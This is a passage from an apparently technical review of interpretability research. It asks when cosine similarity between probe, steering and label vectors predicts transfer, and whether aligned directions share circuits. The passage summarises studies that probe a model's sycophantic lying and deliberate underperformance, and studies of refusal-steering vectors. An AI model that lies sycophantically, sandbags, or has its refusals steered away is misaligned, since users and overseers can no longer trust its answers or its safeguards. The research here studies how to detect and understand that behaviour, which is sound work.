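| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
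| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both the cosine and the AUC level off as s grows. These effects mostly cancel, so a plot of the AUC against the cosine is nearly a straight line. Near a cosine of zero, the AUC rises by about 0.56 per unit of cosine, and the line flattens only as the AUC approaches its maximum.

A short derivation shows that s/√(4 + s²) is exactly the correlation between probe A's scores and task B's labels, coded as 0 and 1. If task B's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels, so probe A's scores correlate with them almost exactly as they do with the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine and the AUC then both measure how well probe A's scores follow task B's labels, which is why the fit is so good.

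Ying and colleagues report that z exceeded 20 on every dataset, which would mean practically no errors. This is puzzling because an AUC of 0.95, the lowest they report for a probe on its own task, needs a z of only 2.3. Their z is probably so high because they computed it on the data that trained the reference probe, and each half had fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. A probe can fit such data perfectly, as the previous section showed. This inflates z but probably helps the linear fit, because the reference probe's scores then match the labels more closely.

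The strong correlation is therefore useful for comparing probes, but researchers can learn little about the network from it. It also isn't a shortcut for testing transfer, because training the reference probe requires labelled examples from task B, which researchers could use to measure the AUC directly.

The theorem also gives no information about circuits, because its formula contains only the weights of two probes and the means and covariance of the activations at one layer. Deleting every later layer of the model would not change the Mahalanobis cosine or the AUC. A Mahalanobis cosine near 1 supports the claim that the two tasks share readable information, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "shared mechanism".

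### Where the prediction fails

The theorem requires a reference probe close to the linear discriminant. With difference-in-means probes on the truthfulness data, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 because Sδ does not generally equal δ, so the weighted dot product no longer equals the gap between the class means.

For these probes, the sign of the ordinary cosine still predicts whether probe A puts task B's class means in the right order, as the first section showed. The size of the cosine doesn't determine probe A's AUC on task B, because the AUC also depends on how much probe A's scores vary within each class, which the cosine doesn't measure.

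Weak class separation causes a different problem. Suppose the best probe on task B has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and so an AUC of 0.76. A probe from task A with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 on task B has an AUC of 0.64 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.54. On a task whose classes are far apart, a probe with the same AUC would have a cosine of only 0.24. The slope between cosine and AUC therefore differs from task to task, and pooling tasks of different difficulty obscures the relationship. In a simulation of this case, Ying and colleagues found an R² of 0.67 across tasks, although the fit within each task was tight.

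Unequal class sizes also change the slope, because the factor ¼ in the formula becomes π(1 − π), where π is the share of positive examples. This share affects the cosine but not the AUC. If only 2 percent of examples are positive, as might happen when monitoring for rare deception, a probe with s = 2 still has an AUC of 0.92, but its Mahalanobis cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.27. A researcher comparing a balanced dataset with an unbalanced one could wrongly conclude that the probe transfers worse to the unbalanced one.

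Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance gives a cosine of exactly s/z, which doesn't level off as the AUC does. On the truthfulness data, this change reduced R² to 0.83.

### Cosines between a model's label vectors

Researchers also compare the vectors with which a model scores its possible outputs. In the last step of a language model, each token y has a label vector g(y), also called an unembedding. The model takes the dot product of each label vector with its final activation f(x) and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

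p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

A cosine of 0.95 between the label vectors for "dog" and "cat" does not imply that the model gives these words similar probabilities, as Nielsen (2026) proves in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*. For any two labels with different vectors, there are two other models that give the same probabilities as the original for every input, one with a cosine of 1 between the two vectors and one with a cosine of −1.

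The proof adds the same vector v to every label vector. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(f(x) · v). That factor cancels, so the probabilities don't change, whatever v is. We call the two label vectors a and b.

- Choosing v = −(a + b)/2 turns them into (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which point in opposite directions.
- Choosing v = −a + (b − a)/2 turns them into (b − a)/2 and 3(b − a)/2, which point in the same direction.

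In Nielsen's worked example, three models make identical predictions even though the cosine between two of their vectors differs. In the first model, the vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) to both instead gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), with a cosine of 1.

Centring the label vectors so that they average to zero removes this ambiguity but doesn't make the cosine a reliable guide. Nielsen gives a centred example with five labels. The vectors (−0.9, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3) have a cosine of 0.8, yet their labels can never tie for the highest probability, because another label is always more probable when the two are equal. The vectors (1.4, 1) and (−0.9, 0.3) have a cosine of about −0.6, but their labels can tie for first place. The cosine remains unreliable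 even when all the vectors are scaled to the same length.

Differences between label vectors are more informative, because v cancels when one is subtracted from another. The dot product f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) is the log of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. Nielsen and Grivas show in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the labels a softmax model can produce. For example, if g(a) − g(b) and g(b) − g(c) point in opposite directions, no activation has a positive dot product with both, so the model can never rank a above b and b above c. They also show that if a model instead makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, the cosines between the label vectors themselves determine which combinations of labels are possible.

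The same ambiguity affects probes with several classes, since these usually have one weight vector per class. Adding the same vector to all of them changes their cosines with another task's class vectors but doesn't change the predictions. A quadratic penalty prevents this by making the class vectors sum to zero. An ordinary two-class probe doesn't have this problem, because its direction is already the difference between two class vectors.

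### Truth directions that transfer, and truth directions that don't

The link between Mahalanobis cosine and transfer first appeared in a study of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, wanted to reconcile reports of a single truth direction in language models with reports that truth probes fail outside their own domain. They collected true and false statements of five types:

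- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as valid and invalid inferences;
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien;
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. The matching honest response came from the same question and biography, but with a user who favoured the model's original answer. For the second dataset, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expected false statements, so true ones counted as lies. Three existing benchmarks covered insider trading, role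 play and deliberate underperformance.

Logistic probes trained on any one of the five truth types transferred well to the others, but did little better than chance on both sets of lies, with an AUC of about 0.55. The probe trained on inverted expectations had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five truth types. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank examples in the wrong order, so it probably detected literal truth to some extent, with the labels reversed. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each.

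Ordinary cosine was misleading here even though the datasets differed less than facts and sycophancy do. It was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. For example, the definitional probe had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical statements. Ying and colleagues attribute the low cosines to their data effectively occupying fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions, which leaves thousands of directions where the probe weights are mostly noise. A low ordinary cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a concept differently in two tasks.

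The jointly trained probe shows that one direction can work on two datasets even when transfer between them is poor. Ying and colleagues call such a direction domain-general, but it need not correspond to anything the domains share. Suppose task A's classes are at +1 and −1 on the first axis and zero on the second, while task B's classes are at zero on the first axis and +1 and −1 on the second. The tasks' separate probes are at right angles and do not transfer, but a joint probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both tasks perfectly because it adds the two signals. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

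They looked for directions of different generality using two methods of removing information. The first builds on iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, removes its direction from the activations and fits another to what remains. They began with probes trained on all domains, then removed directions that worked for groups of domains, and finally fitted a probe to each domain separately. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After the removals, the single-domain probes remained accurate on their own domains but were mostly near chance on the others.

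The last directions are likely to be domain-specific because the method first removes whatever the domains share. The fact that they remain accurate is more informative, since it shows that each domain also has information of its own. The general directions are harder to interpret. Even several orthogonal general directions could be combinations of specific ones, because each domain has several specific directions that can contribute.

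The second method was to erase all linear information about one truth type and retrain the probes. Probes for the other types remained perfect on their own data but transferred to only some domains. Which transfers failed depended on both the type erased and the type used for training. This pattern fits a set of partly overlapping directions. It is harder to explain with a single truth direction or with a completely separate direction for each domain.

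Training can change how much these directions overlap. Probes for the four non-ethical truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the chat version. The Qwen models showed a similar decline only when the probes were regularised much more strongly, so the measured overlap depends partly on how the probes are fitted.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. On average, domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05, whereas the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The specific directions that helped mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both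 answers more likely, but increased the wrong answer's log-probability more.

These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05, and a decrease of 0.07 multiplies them by about 0.93. Attributing changes of this size to truth would require a comparison with random directions of the same length. The test also favours directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one, so how well a direction's training data matches the test questions may matter more than how general it is. Still, the direction that transferred best as a probe was not the best for steering.

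### Does the cosine predict what steering will do?

Geometry suggests a weaker relationship for steering. Adding a small multiple α of a direction v_A to the activations changes the model's output on task B by approximately α v_A · g_B, where g_B is the gradient, the direction in activation space to which that output is most sensitive. The effect therefore depends on the angle between v_A and g_B. The cosine between v_A and task B's direction v_B predicts the effect well only if v_B resembles g_B, which depends on the model's later layers.

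Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the prediction with contrastive steering vectors in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that match a behaviour and answers that oppose it. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and accepting correction. Raj added the vector for one behaviour and measured how the probability of the matching answer changed on questions about another. Raj gave all the vectors the same strength relative to the typical length of the activations. Testing 42 ordered pairs at seven depths in each model gave 1,176 measurements.

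The cosine between two vectors had an overall rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect, and between 0.21 and 0.37 in each of the four models. Raj tested the overall correlation against all 5,040 ways of assigning the behaviour labels. No other assignment gave a correlation as strong, so the p-value was 0.0002, the smallest the test can give. But when Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the cosines and effects, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

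A positive cosine thus makes it somewhat more likely that steering one behaviour will increase the other, but a larger cosine does not reliably mean a larger effect. This may be partly because the effects were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was about 0.036 at the most responsive depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the others. The cosine is also the same whichever vector a researcher adds, so it cannot predict whether sycophancy affects refusal more than refusal affects sycophancy.

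*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model do a task without being shown examples. Nadaf computed each vector as the mean activation after 15 worked examples minus the mean activation without any. The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, in six models. Each task had eight prompt templates, and Nadaf tested whether a vector from one template worked in another. The cosines therefore compare different wordings of a single task, which should be an easier case than different tasks.

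The task a vector came from explained 40 to 59 percent of the variance in transfer accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Pooled over tasks, the correlation between cosine and transfer ranged from −0.20 to +0.13. Nadaf also reports the rate of cases with a cosine above 0.80 but a transfer accuracy below 0.40, which ranged from 35 percent in one model to 78 percent in another.

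Those rates probably exaggerate how poorly the cosine predicts transfer. One Llama model had 4,616 such cases but only 672 ordered pairs of templates, so the count evidently includes the same pairs at many layers, including some layers unsuitable for steering. Many vectors also failed on their own templates, and a vector can't transfer an ability it doesn't induce, however high the cosine. A vector's accuracy on its own template correlated with its accuracy on others at 0.80 to 0.93. Nadaf also shuffled the data to estimate how many high-cosine failures would arise by chance. The actual number was significantly higher for six of the 12 tasks in one Gemma model, but for none in two of the other models.

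Pooling tasks can distort or even reverse these correlations. The table gives an invented example with two pairs of templates from an easy task and two from a hard one.

| Task | Cosine between templates | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.20 |

Within each task, a higher cosine goes with better transfer, but the correlation over all four pairs is −0.89 because the hard task has both the higher cosines and the lower accuracies. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An earlier study by Nadaf, with only three tasks, found a pooled correlation of −0.57 that disappeared within individual tasks. In the larger study, the Mistral models still had a negative pooled correlation, but the instruction-tuned version averaged +0.14 within tasks.

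Pooling results across tasks can create a positive correlation between cosine and transfer if easy tasks happen to have higher cosines than hard ones. To show that cosine predicts transfer, researchers should therefore report the correlation within tasks, or at least how much cosine improves the prediction after accounting for task difficulty.

### A readable direction that the model did not use

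The gap between reading and steering is widest in a study of dates. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe recovered the day of the year from the activations with an R² of 0.98 at the layer where they intervened. Removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing a random subspace. The drop should have been larger if the model works out durations from this representation.

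At the same layer, they used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find a four-dimensional subspace that the answers depended on. Removing it reduced accuracy from 42 percent to zero. The average angle between this subspace and the probe's was 88 degrees, which is what two random subspaces of this size would have in 2,304 dimensions. They found the same pattern on two other tasks in the same model.

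| Task | Angle between subspaces | Change in accuracy without the probe's subspace | Change in accuracy without the optimised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days between dates | 87.9° | −0.6 points | −42 points |
| Distance on a number line | 88.4° | +6 points | −20 points |
| Single-digit addition | 88.1° | 0 points | −68 points |

Fadnavis and colleagues replicated the contrast on dates in three more models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each model, removing the optimised subspace lowered performance by 42 to 51 points, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect.

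They explain the gap by what determines each direction. The probe's direction depends on the covariance of the activations and on how the activations vary with the date. The direction that most affects the answer depends on the gradient of the output, and so on the rest of the network. Mathematically, the two need not coincide. As a check, they computed the gradients directly. The subspace spanned by the gradients was at 88.9 degrees to the probe's, again no closer than chance, and at 85.3 degrees to the optimised one, slightly closer than chance.

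The evidence that the model doesn't use the probe's direction is stronger than the evidence about what it uses instead. Removing one probe's direction can leave other copies of the same information, but Fadnavis and colleagues also tried methods that erase linearly readable information more thoroughly, and these did no damage either. The later layers could still compute the date from nonlinear traces, such as which month and day tokens are present.

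The optimised subspace is harder to interpret. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 69. Guessing at random from Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a log-probability of about −12 per token, or −37 for a three-digit answer. This suggests that the removal did more than delete a duration and pushed the model into a state it never normally enters. The features most aligned with the subspace at this layer respond to forms of the verb "to be", so it may carry part of the question's grammar. But the drop in accuracy was 12.6 times the average drop on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars, so the damage was not completely general.

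A successful probe can imply little about what a model has learned. In Pythia 1.4B, a probe for dates reached an R² of 0.956 before the model was trained. The random weights preserve enough about the input tokens for a probe to recover the date, although the network can't calculate anything with it. Two date probes fitted on different tasks in such a network could also be very similar, even though they would have no learned mechanism to share.

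A model may still use some readable directions. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, for example, adding a difference-in-means direction strongly changed how the model judged the stakes of a conversation. Fadnavis and colleagues instead fitted regression probes, whose directions can differ greatly from the difference in means. Researchers need to test whether the model uses a readable direction for each direction and each task.

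Conversely, a vector can steer the model even when the answer is hard to read from its activations. Nadaf tried to read answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. In one Llama model, a function vector for naming capitals raised accuracy to 88 percent, but the correct capital was among the lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6 percent of prompts without the vector and at most 7.8 percent with it. Ten of the 72 combinations of task and model showed this pattern. In five of the ten, a small nonlinear probe could recover the answer, so the information was present in a form the output layer could not decode. In the other five, none of the decoders Nadaf tried could recover it.

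## Can aligned directions come from different circuits, and different directions from one mechanism?

The residual stream holds only the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a direction in it does not determine the circuit behind it. Two tasks can have the same probe direction even if different attention heads write the signal and different later components read it.

### A toy model with one direction and two circuits

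Suppose a small network answers yes-or-no questions on two tasks, A and B. Let y be +1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". On task A, head 1 computes y and adds y·u to the residual stream, where u is a fixed unit vector, while head 2 adds nothing. On task B, head 2 adds y·u and head 1 adds nothing. The stream also holds a marker t along a direction perpendicular to u, with t = 1 on task A and t = 0 on task B.

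Two neurons take these signals as input. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(y + 2t − 2) and neuron 2 computes ReLU(y − 2t), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. On task A, neuron 1 outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", while neuron 2 always outputs 0. On task B, neuron 2 outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", while neuron 1 always outputs 0. The network answers "yes" if the two outputs add up to more than 0.5.

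The difference in means is 2u on both tasks, because the marker is constant within each task and cancels, so the cosine between the two directions is exactly 1. A probe fitted on task A classifies task B perfectly, and adding 2u to an activation turns a "no" into a "yes" on either task. The table shows accuracy after setting one part of the network to zero, if half the correct answers on each task are "yes".

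| Ablated part | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Direction u | 50% | 50% |
| Head 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Head 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Neuron 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Neuron 2 | 100% | 50% |

Cosine similarity, probe transfer, steering and even ablating the direction all give the results that one shared circuit would give. Only ablating heads and neurons shows that there are two circuits. The network uses the same direction on both tasks, but entirely different components write to it and read from it for each.

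The same signal can also have opposite effects in two tasks. Suppose y now records whether a statement is true. The question in task A is whether the statement is true, and in task B whether it is false. Neuron 2 then has to push the network towards "no" when y is +1. The two truth directions still have a cosine of 1, but adding u pushes the network towards "yes" on task A and "no" on task B.

### One commitment direction with changing readers

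Real language models also read one direction with opposite effects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) found this in a study of self-commitment, in which a model's answer to one yes-or-no question changes how it answers a different question about the same thing. Armstrong took 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups and wrote six questions for each, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong then asked every pair of questions about the same item in both orders, for a total of 3,600 ordered pairs.

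For each pair of questions, Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first, then measured the log-odds of "Yes" on the second. The coupling is the log-odds after a first "Yes" minus the log-odds after a first "No". The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the model's computation must start at that token.

The commitment direction for a question is the difference between the residual stream after "Yes" and after "No", measured at the answer token. Armstrong computed these directions in 22 open-weight models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The cosine between two questions' directions predicted the questions' coupling on held-out entities, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85. The correlations remained positive, from 0.27 to 0.68, after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's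 states before it answered.

Armstrong then averaged the directions over questions to get one shared direction per layer. Ablating these directions across a band of layers left at most 15 percent of the coupling in any model, and at most 17 percent when Armstrong split the pairs by the model's confidence. Ablating a random direction left 75 to 106 percent in the 19 instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow instructions. This is strong evidence that each model uses the same direction across many questions.

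Some of the sharing comes from the design, because every commitment direction starts from the same two tokens, "Yes" and "No", and their difference at the embedding layer is identical for all questions. In some models, the ablation also changed many answers to questions asked on their own, and Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a general disposition to answer yes or no. But the answer tokens can't explain the whole result, because they are the same for every pair and so can't predict which pairs are strongly coupled.

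The ablation can also do unrelated damage. Applying it at every token multiplied Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 15. The damage was greatest in models whose commitment direction lay close to the direction in which activations on ordinary text vary most. When Armstrong ablated every token except the first, perplexity rose by at most 1.3 percent in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, and the coupling still disappeared almost completely.

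The attention heads that read the direction varied much more across models than the direction itself. The ten most important heads carried all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models and in all three base models, which had no instruction tuning, but only 28 to 40 percent in the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Instruction tuning also changed the sign of the effect for many questions. Armstrong added a fixed step along the shared direction and counted the second questions on which the step pushed the answer the opposite way.

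| Model | Opposite effect before instruction tuning | Opposite effect after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% of questions | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% (96% in a later release) |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% |

In the later release of Qwen3-4B, changing the system prompt reversed the effect. The coupling was positive in 12 percent of pairs when the prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81 percent when it described a helpful assistant. The ten heads that carried the coupling under the survey prompt carried −70 percent of it under the assistant prompt. In the other five models that Armstrong tested this way, the two prompts gave similar maps of important heads, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.86.

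Most of this variation is therefore between models or prompts, not between tasks in one model. The exception is the sign of the response, since within most of the models some questions respond positively to the shared direction and others negatively, as in the truth-and-falsehood version of the toy model. The strength of the second question's response also predicted the coupling in 19 of 20 models, while the strength of the signal written during the first question did not.

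But Armstrong ranked the heads over all pairs together. Questions with opposite signs could use different heads, or the same heads could have opposite effects depending on the question. In the smaller models, removing the ten most important heads left a coupling of −15 to −36 percent, which hints at separate readers. The remaining heads must have pushed the other way, unless later components were compensating for the removal.

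### Separable kinds of sycophancy with mostly shared heads

Differences between representations are no more reliable than similarities as evidence about circuits. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) covers three modes of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of the truth. Gemma-2-9B-it was tested on 948 situations with social pressure to agree, each under four system prompts. Three prompts described people who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and the fourth described a balanced and honest person.

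From layer 14 on, linear probes identified the mode perfectly, which alone is unsurprising because the system prompts use different words. But probes trained on situations without any persona prompt also separated the modes with 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 18.

The researchers then ablated each of the 96 attention heads in six layers. For 26 heads, ablation did selectively more damage in the warm mode. None of the tested heads was selective for the approval-seeking or conflict-avoidant mode, even though both modes were perfectly separable. The approval-seeking mode had the most compact representation of the three. Adding its eight main directions to a neutral run recovered 98 percent of the change in behaviour, even though its computation used shared heads.

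The evidence for a separate warm circuit is also weak. Jain and colleagues measured selectivity as the damage to one mode divided by the average damage to the other two. If the warm mode were easier to damage than the others, many heads would look selective for it and none for the others, which is the pattern they found. Ablating all of the warm mode's most important heads together produced less than 5 percent of the layer's causal effect. The results fit a largely shared set of heads better than the "distinct attention circuitry" described in the abstract.

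The three modes also share a dominant direction and differ mainly along directions with less variance. The warm mode could therefore be a case of aligned directions with partly different heads, but the alignment may come from how Jain and colleagues built the vectors. They subtracted the same neutral persona's activations for every mode, and a shared neutral class tends to align directions regardless of the concepts. Their findings also come from only one model.

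### Factual recall and modular addition

The idea that several mechanisms can produce one output is older than these studies. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that language models recall facts through several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up. None was enough on its own, but together they reliably produced the correct answer.

As an invented example, suppose a model is completing "Mount Fuji is in the country of". One component might raise the scores of everything associated with Mount Fuji, including "Japan", "snow" and "volcano", and another might raise the scores of all countries. Only "Japan" gets both increases. Both components write partly along the direction that favours "Japan", and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. But the mechanisms in factual recall work together on one task, so this is not a case of two tasks with separate circuits.

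The other example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that small networks learn this task in at least two ways. Both start by placing each number a at the point (cos ka, sin ka) on a circle, where k sets how far each step turns. In the clock algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of a and b to get the angle k(a + b), then gives each candidate answer c the score

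cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is highest for the correct sum.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the steps of the pizza algorithm. The network first averages the two points. Their average lies on the line through the centre of the circle at the angle k(a + b)/2, and it is closer to the centre the further apart the two points are. The network then doubles the angle, and the score becomes

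|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour clock, the average of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average lies at the centre and the pizza algorithm gives every candidate answer a score of 0. The clock algorithm doesn't have this problem. A network using the pizza algorithm can get around it by also using another value of k, since points that go around the circle twice as fast put 1 and 7 in the same place.

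The clock and pizza algorithms both end with the angle k(a + b), so a probe for the sum could find a similar circle in a network using either one. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks moved between the two algorithms as their width and attention strength changed, and that they often ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once.

Later work questions whether these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions, though it accepts that their neurons differ in detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons that form each representation, compared hundreds of circuits, and concluded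 that networks with fixed and with trainable attention use the same algorithm and equivalent representations.

Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. The equations above differ, but both compute a sum as an angle and combine several frequencies to pick out the answer. Anyone who claims that two tasks use "different mechanisms" should therefore state how much detail must match. The original comparison was also between separately trained networks. Their activation spaces share no axes, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other has no meaning until someone aligns the two spaces.

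### Does any case pass a strict test?

To match the toy model, a real case would need a single model that uses aligned directions on two tasks but has components that matter on only one of them.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that gave worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that gave instructions for the same task. For each format, they found the 20 attention heads that contributed most across about 50 tasks and built function vectors from their outputs.

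The two formats shared only seven of the 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. Even four is far more than the roughly 0.4 expected by chance in the larger models, which have 1,024 heads. Heads chosen with instructions also worked better for building example-based vectors than heads chosen with examples did for building instruction-based vectors, so the two formats' heads are not cleanly divided. A difference in heads doesn't by itself show whether the complete vectors point the same way.

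The answer may also depend on how researchers pick the heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) also compared examples with instructions, but looked at what it calls lexical task heads. The models used some of these heads for both formats, and those heads generated the same outputs in each. For unrelated tasks, the models often used different heads.

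Even small changes to a task can affect whether a circuit works. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits for variants of the same task and tested each on the other variants. In 86 of 136 pairs, one circuit worked on the other's variant but not the reverse. The circuits in these pairs shared about the same fraction of edges (0.55) as those in pairs that transferred both ways (0.54). The fraction was lower when neither circuit transferred (0.45). Edge overlap alone is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits are interchangeable.

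Extracted circuits can also differ only because of how they were extracted. Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that had different edges but worked on one another's inputs, and running the model with only one of these circuits left the geometry of its residual stream almost unchanged. The best evidence for separate mechanisms therefore comes from pairs of circuits where neither works on the other's inputs, but nobody has shown that the directions in those pairs are aligned.

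| Case | One model? | Two tasks? | Aligned directions? | Separate components? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-commitment | Yes | Different questions of one kind | Yes, and the model uses them | Unknown for individual questions |
| Sycophancy modes | Yes | Three modes of one behaviour | Yes, perhaps partly by design | Weak evidence for one mode |
| Examples and instructions | Yes | One task in two formats | Unknown | Mostly |
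| Factual recall | Yes | One task | Partly, towards the right answer | Yes, but they work together |
| Clock and pizza | No | One task | Not comparable | Disputed |

None of these cases passes the whole test. The two GPT-2 Medium tasks described earlier are real tasks in one model, and they share most of the heads that copy the answer but differ in some of the heads that guide those copying heads. But that study compared heads, not directions. The toy model proves that aligned directions can come from separate circuits, and nothing in a transformer's architecture prevents this, but these studies don't estimate how often it happens.

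### Different refusal vectors with one downstream circuit

There is better evidence for the reverse case, in which different directions work through the same components. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha compared three vectors that control whether a chat model refuses a request in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026). One was a difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions. They trained the other two, one to make suitable responses more likely and one to favour them over contrasting responses. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

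To find the circuit for each vector, Cheng and colleagues ran the model with and without steering. They estimated how much each edge contributed to the change in every token of the response, and kept the most important edges. They then steered the model while holding all other edges at their unsteered values. About 10 percent of the edges were enough to recover 85 percent of the steering effect.

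In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, about 90 percent of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector were typically also in a larger circuit for another. More importantly, a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10 percent.

Vectors with low cosine similarity can act through the same mechanism if they share a part that affects later components and differ in parts that don't, much as probes with very different weights can classify the same data. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this. They could set 85 to 96 percent of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the methods agreed on some of the important entries. The low cosines therefore come partly from entries that have little effect.

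This result covers only the components that read the vectors. The researchers added the vectors themselves and searched for circuits only from the steering layer onwards, so the comparison doesn't show which components normally write a refusal signal. A circuit for an unrelated steering vector would be a stricter comparison than random edges, because many interventions that change a response may pass through some of the same late components.

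Even perpendicular directions can interact. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and found that ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter criterion, under which two directions are independent only if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged throughout the network.

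### Numbers in rotated coordinates

Two tasks may also use the same arrangement of values in different directions. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma4-12B-it to add or subtract numbers shown as text or as an image. For each of the four conditions, they used distributed alignment search to find a 22-dimensional subspace of the residual stream at layer 43 that controlled the answer. Replacing one problem's coordinates in a subspace with another's made the model give the second problem's answer in 69 to 86 percent of cases.

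They then tested whether a subspace from one condition worked in another. A recovery of 100 percent means the subspace worked as well as the target condition's own, and 0 percent means it did no better than a random one.

| Change between conditions | Recovery when copying the subspace directly |
|---|---|
| Operation only | 77.3% |
| Text to image or image to text, same operation | 53.2% |
| All eight pairs that cross between text and images | 45.5% |

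The eight pairs ranged from 23.4 to 69.2 percent. Image subspaces worked considerably better on text than text subspaces did on images.

Juan and colleagues next fitted a rotation and a single scaling factor to map the shifts between numbers in one condition onto the corresponding shifts in another. For pairs with the same operation, this raised recovery from 53.2 to 91.4 percent on problems not used for fitting. Rotation alone reached 71.8 percent, and scaling alone reached 0.6 percent. Shifts in the image conditions were about two-thirds as long as those in text.

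A cosine can miss structure that two conditions share. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that going from 52 to 71 moves the activation by (1, 0) in the text condition and by (0, 0.65) in the image condition. These two shifts have a cosine of 0. But if every other shift turns by the same 90 degrees and shrinks by the same factor, the two conditions represent numbers in the same way, apart from rotation and scale.

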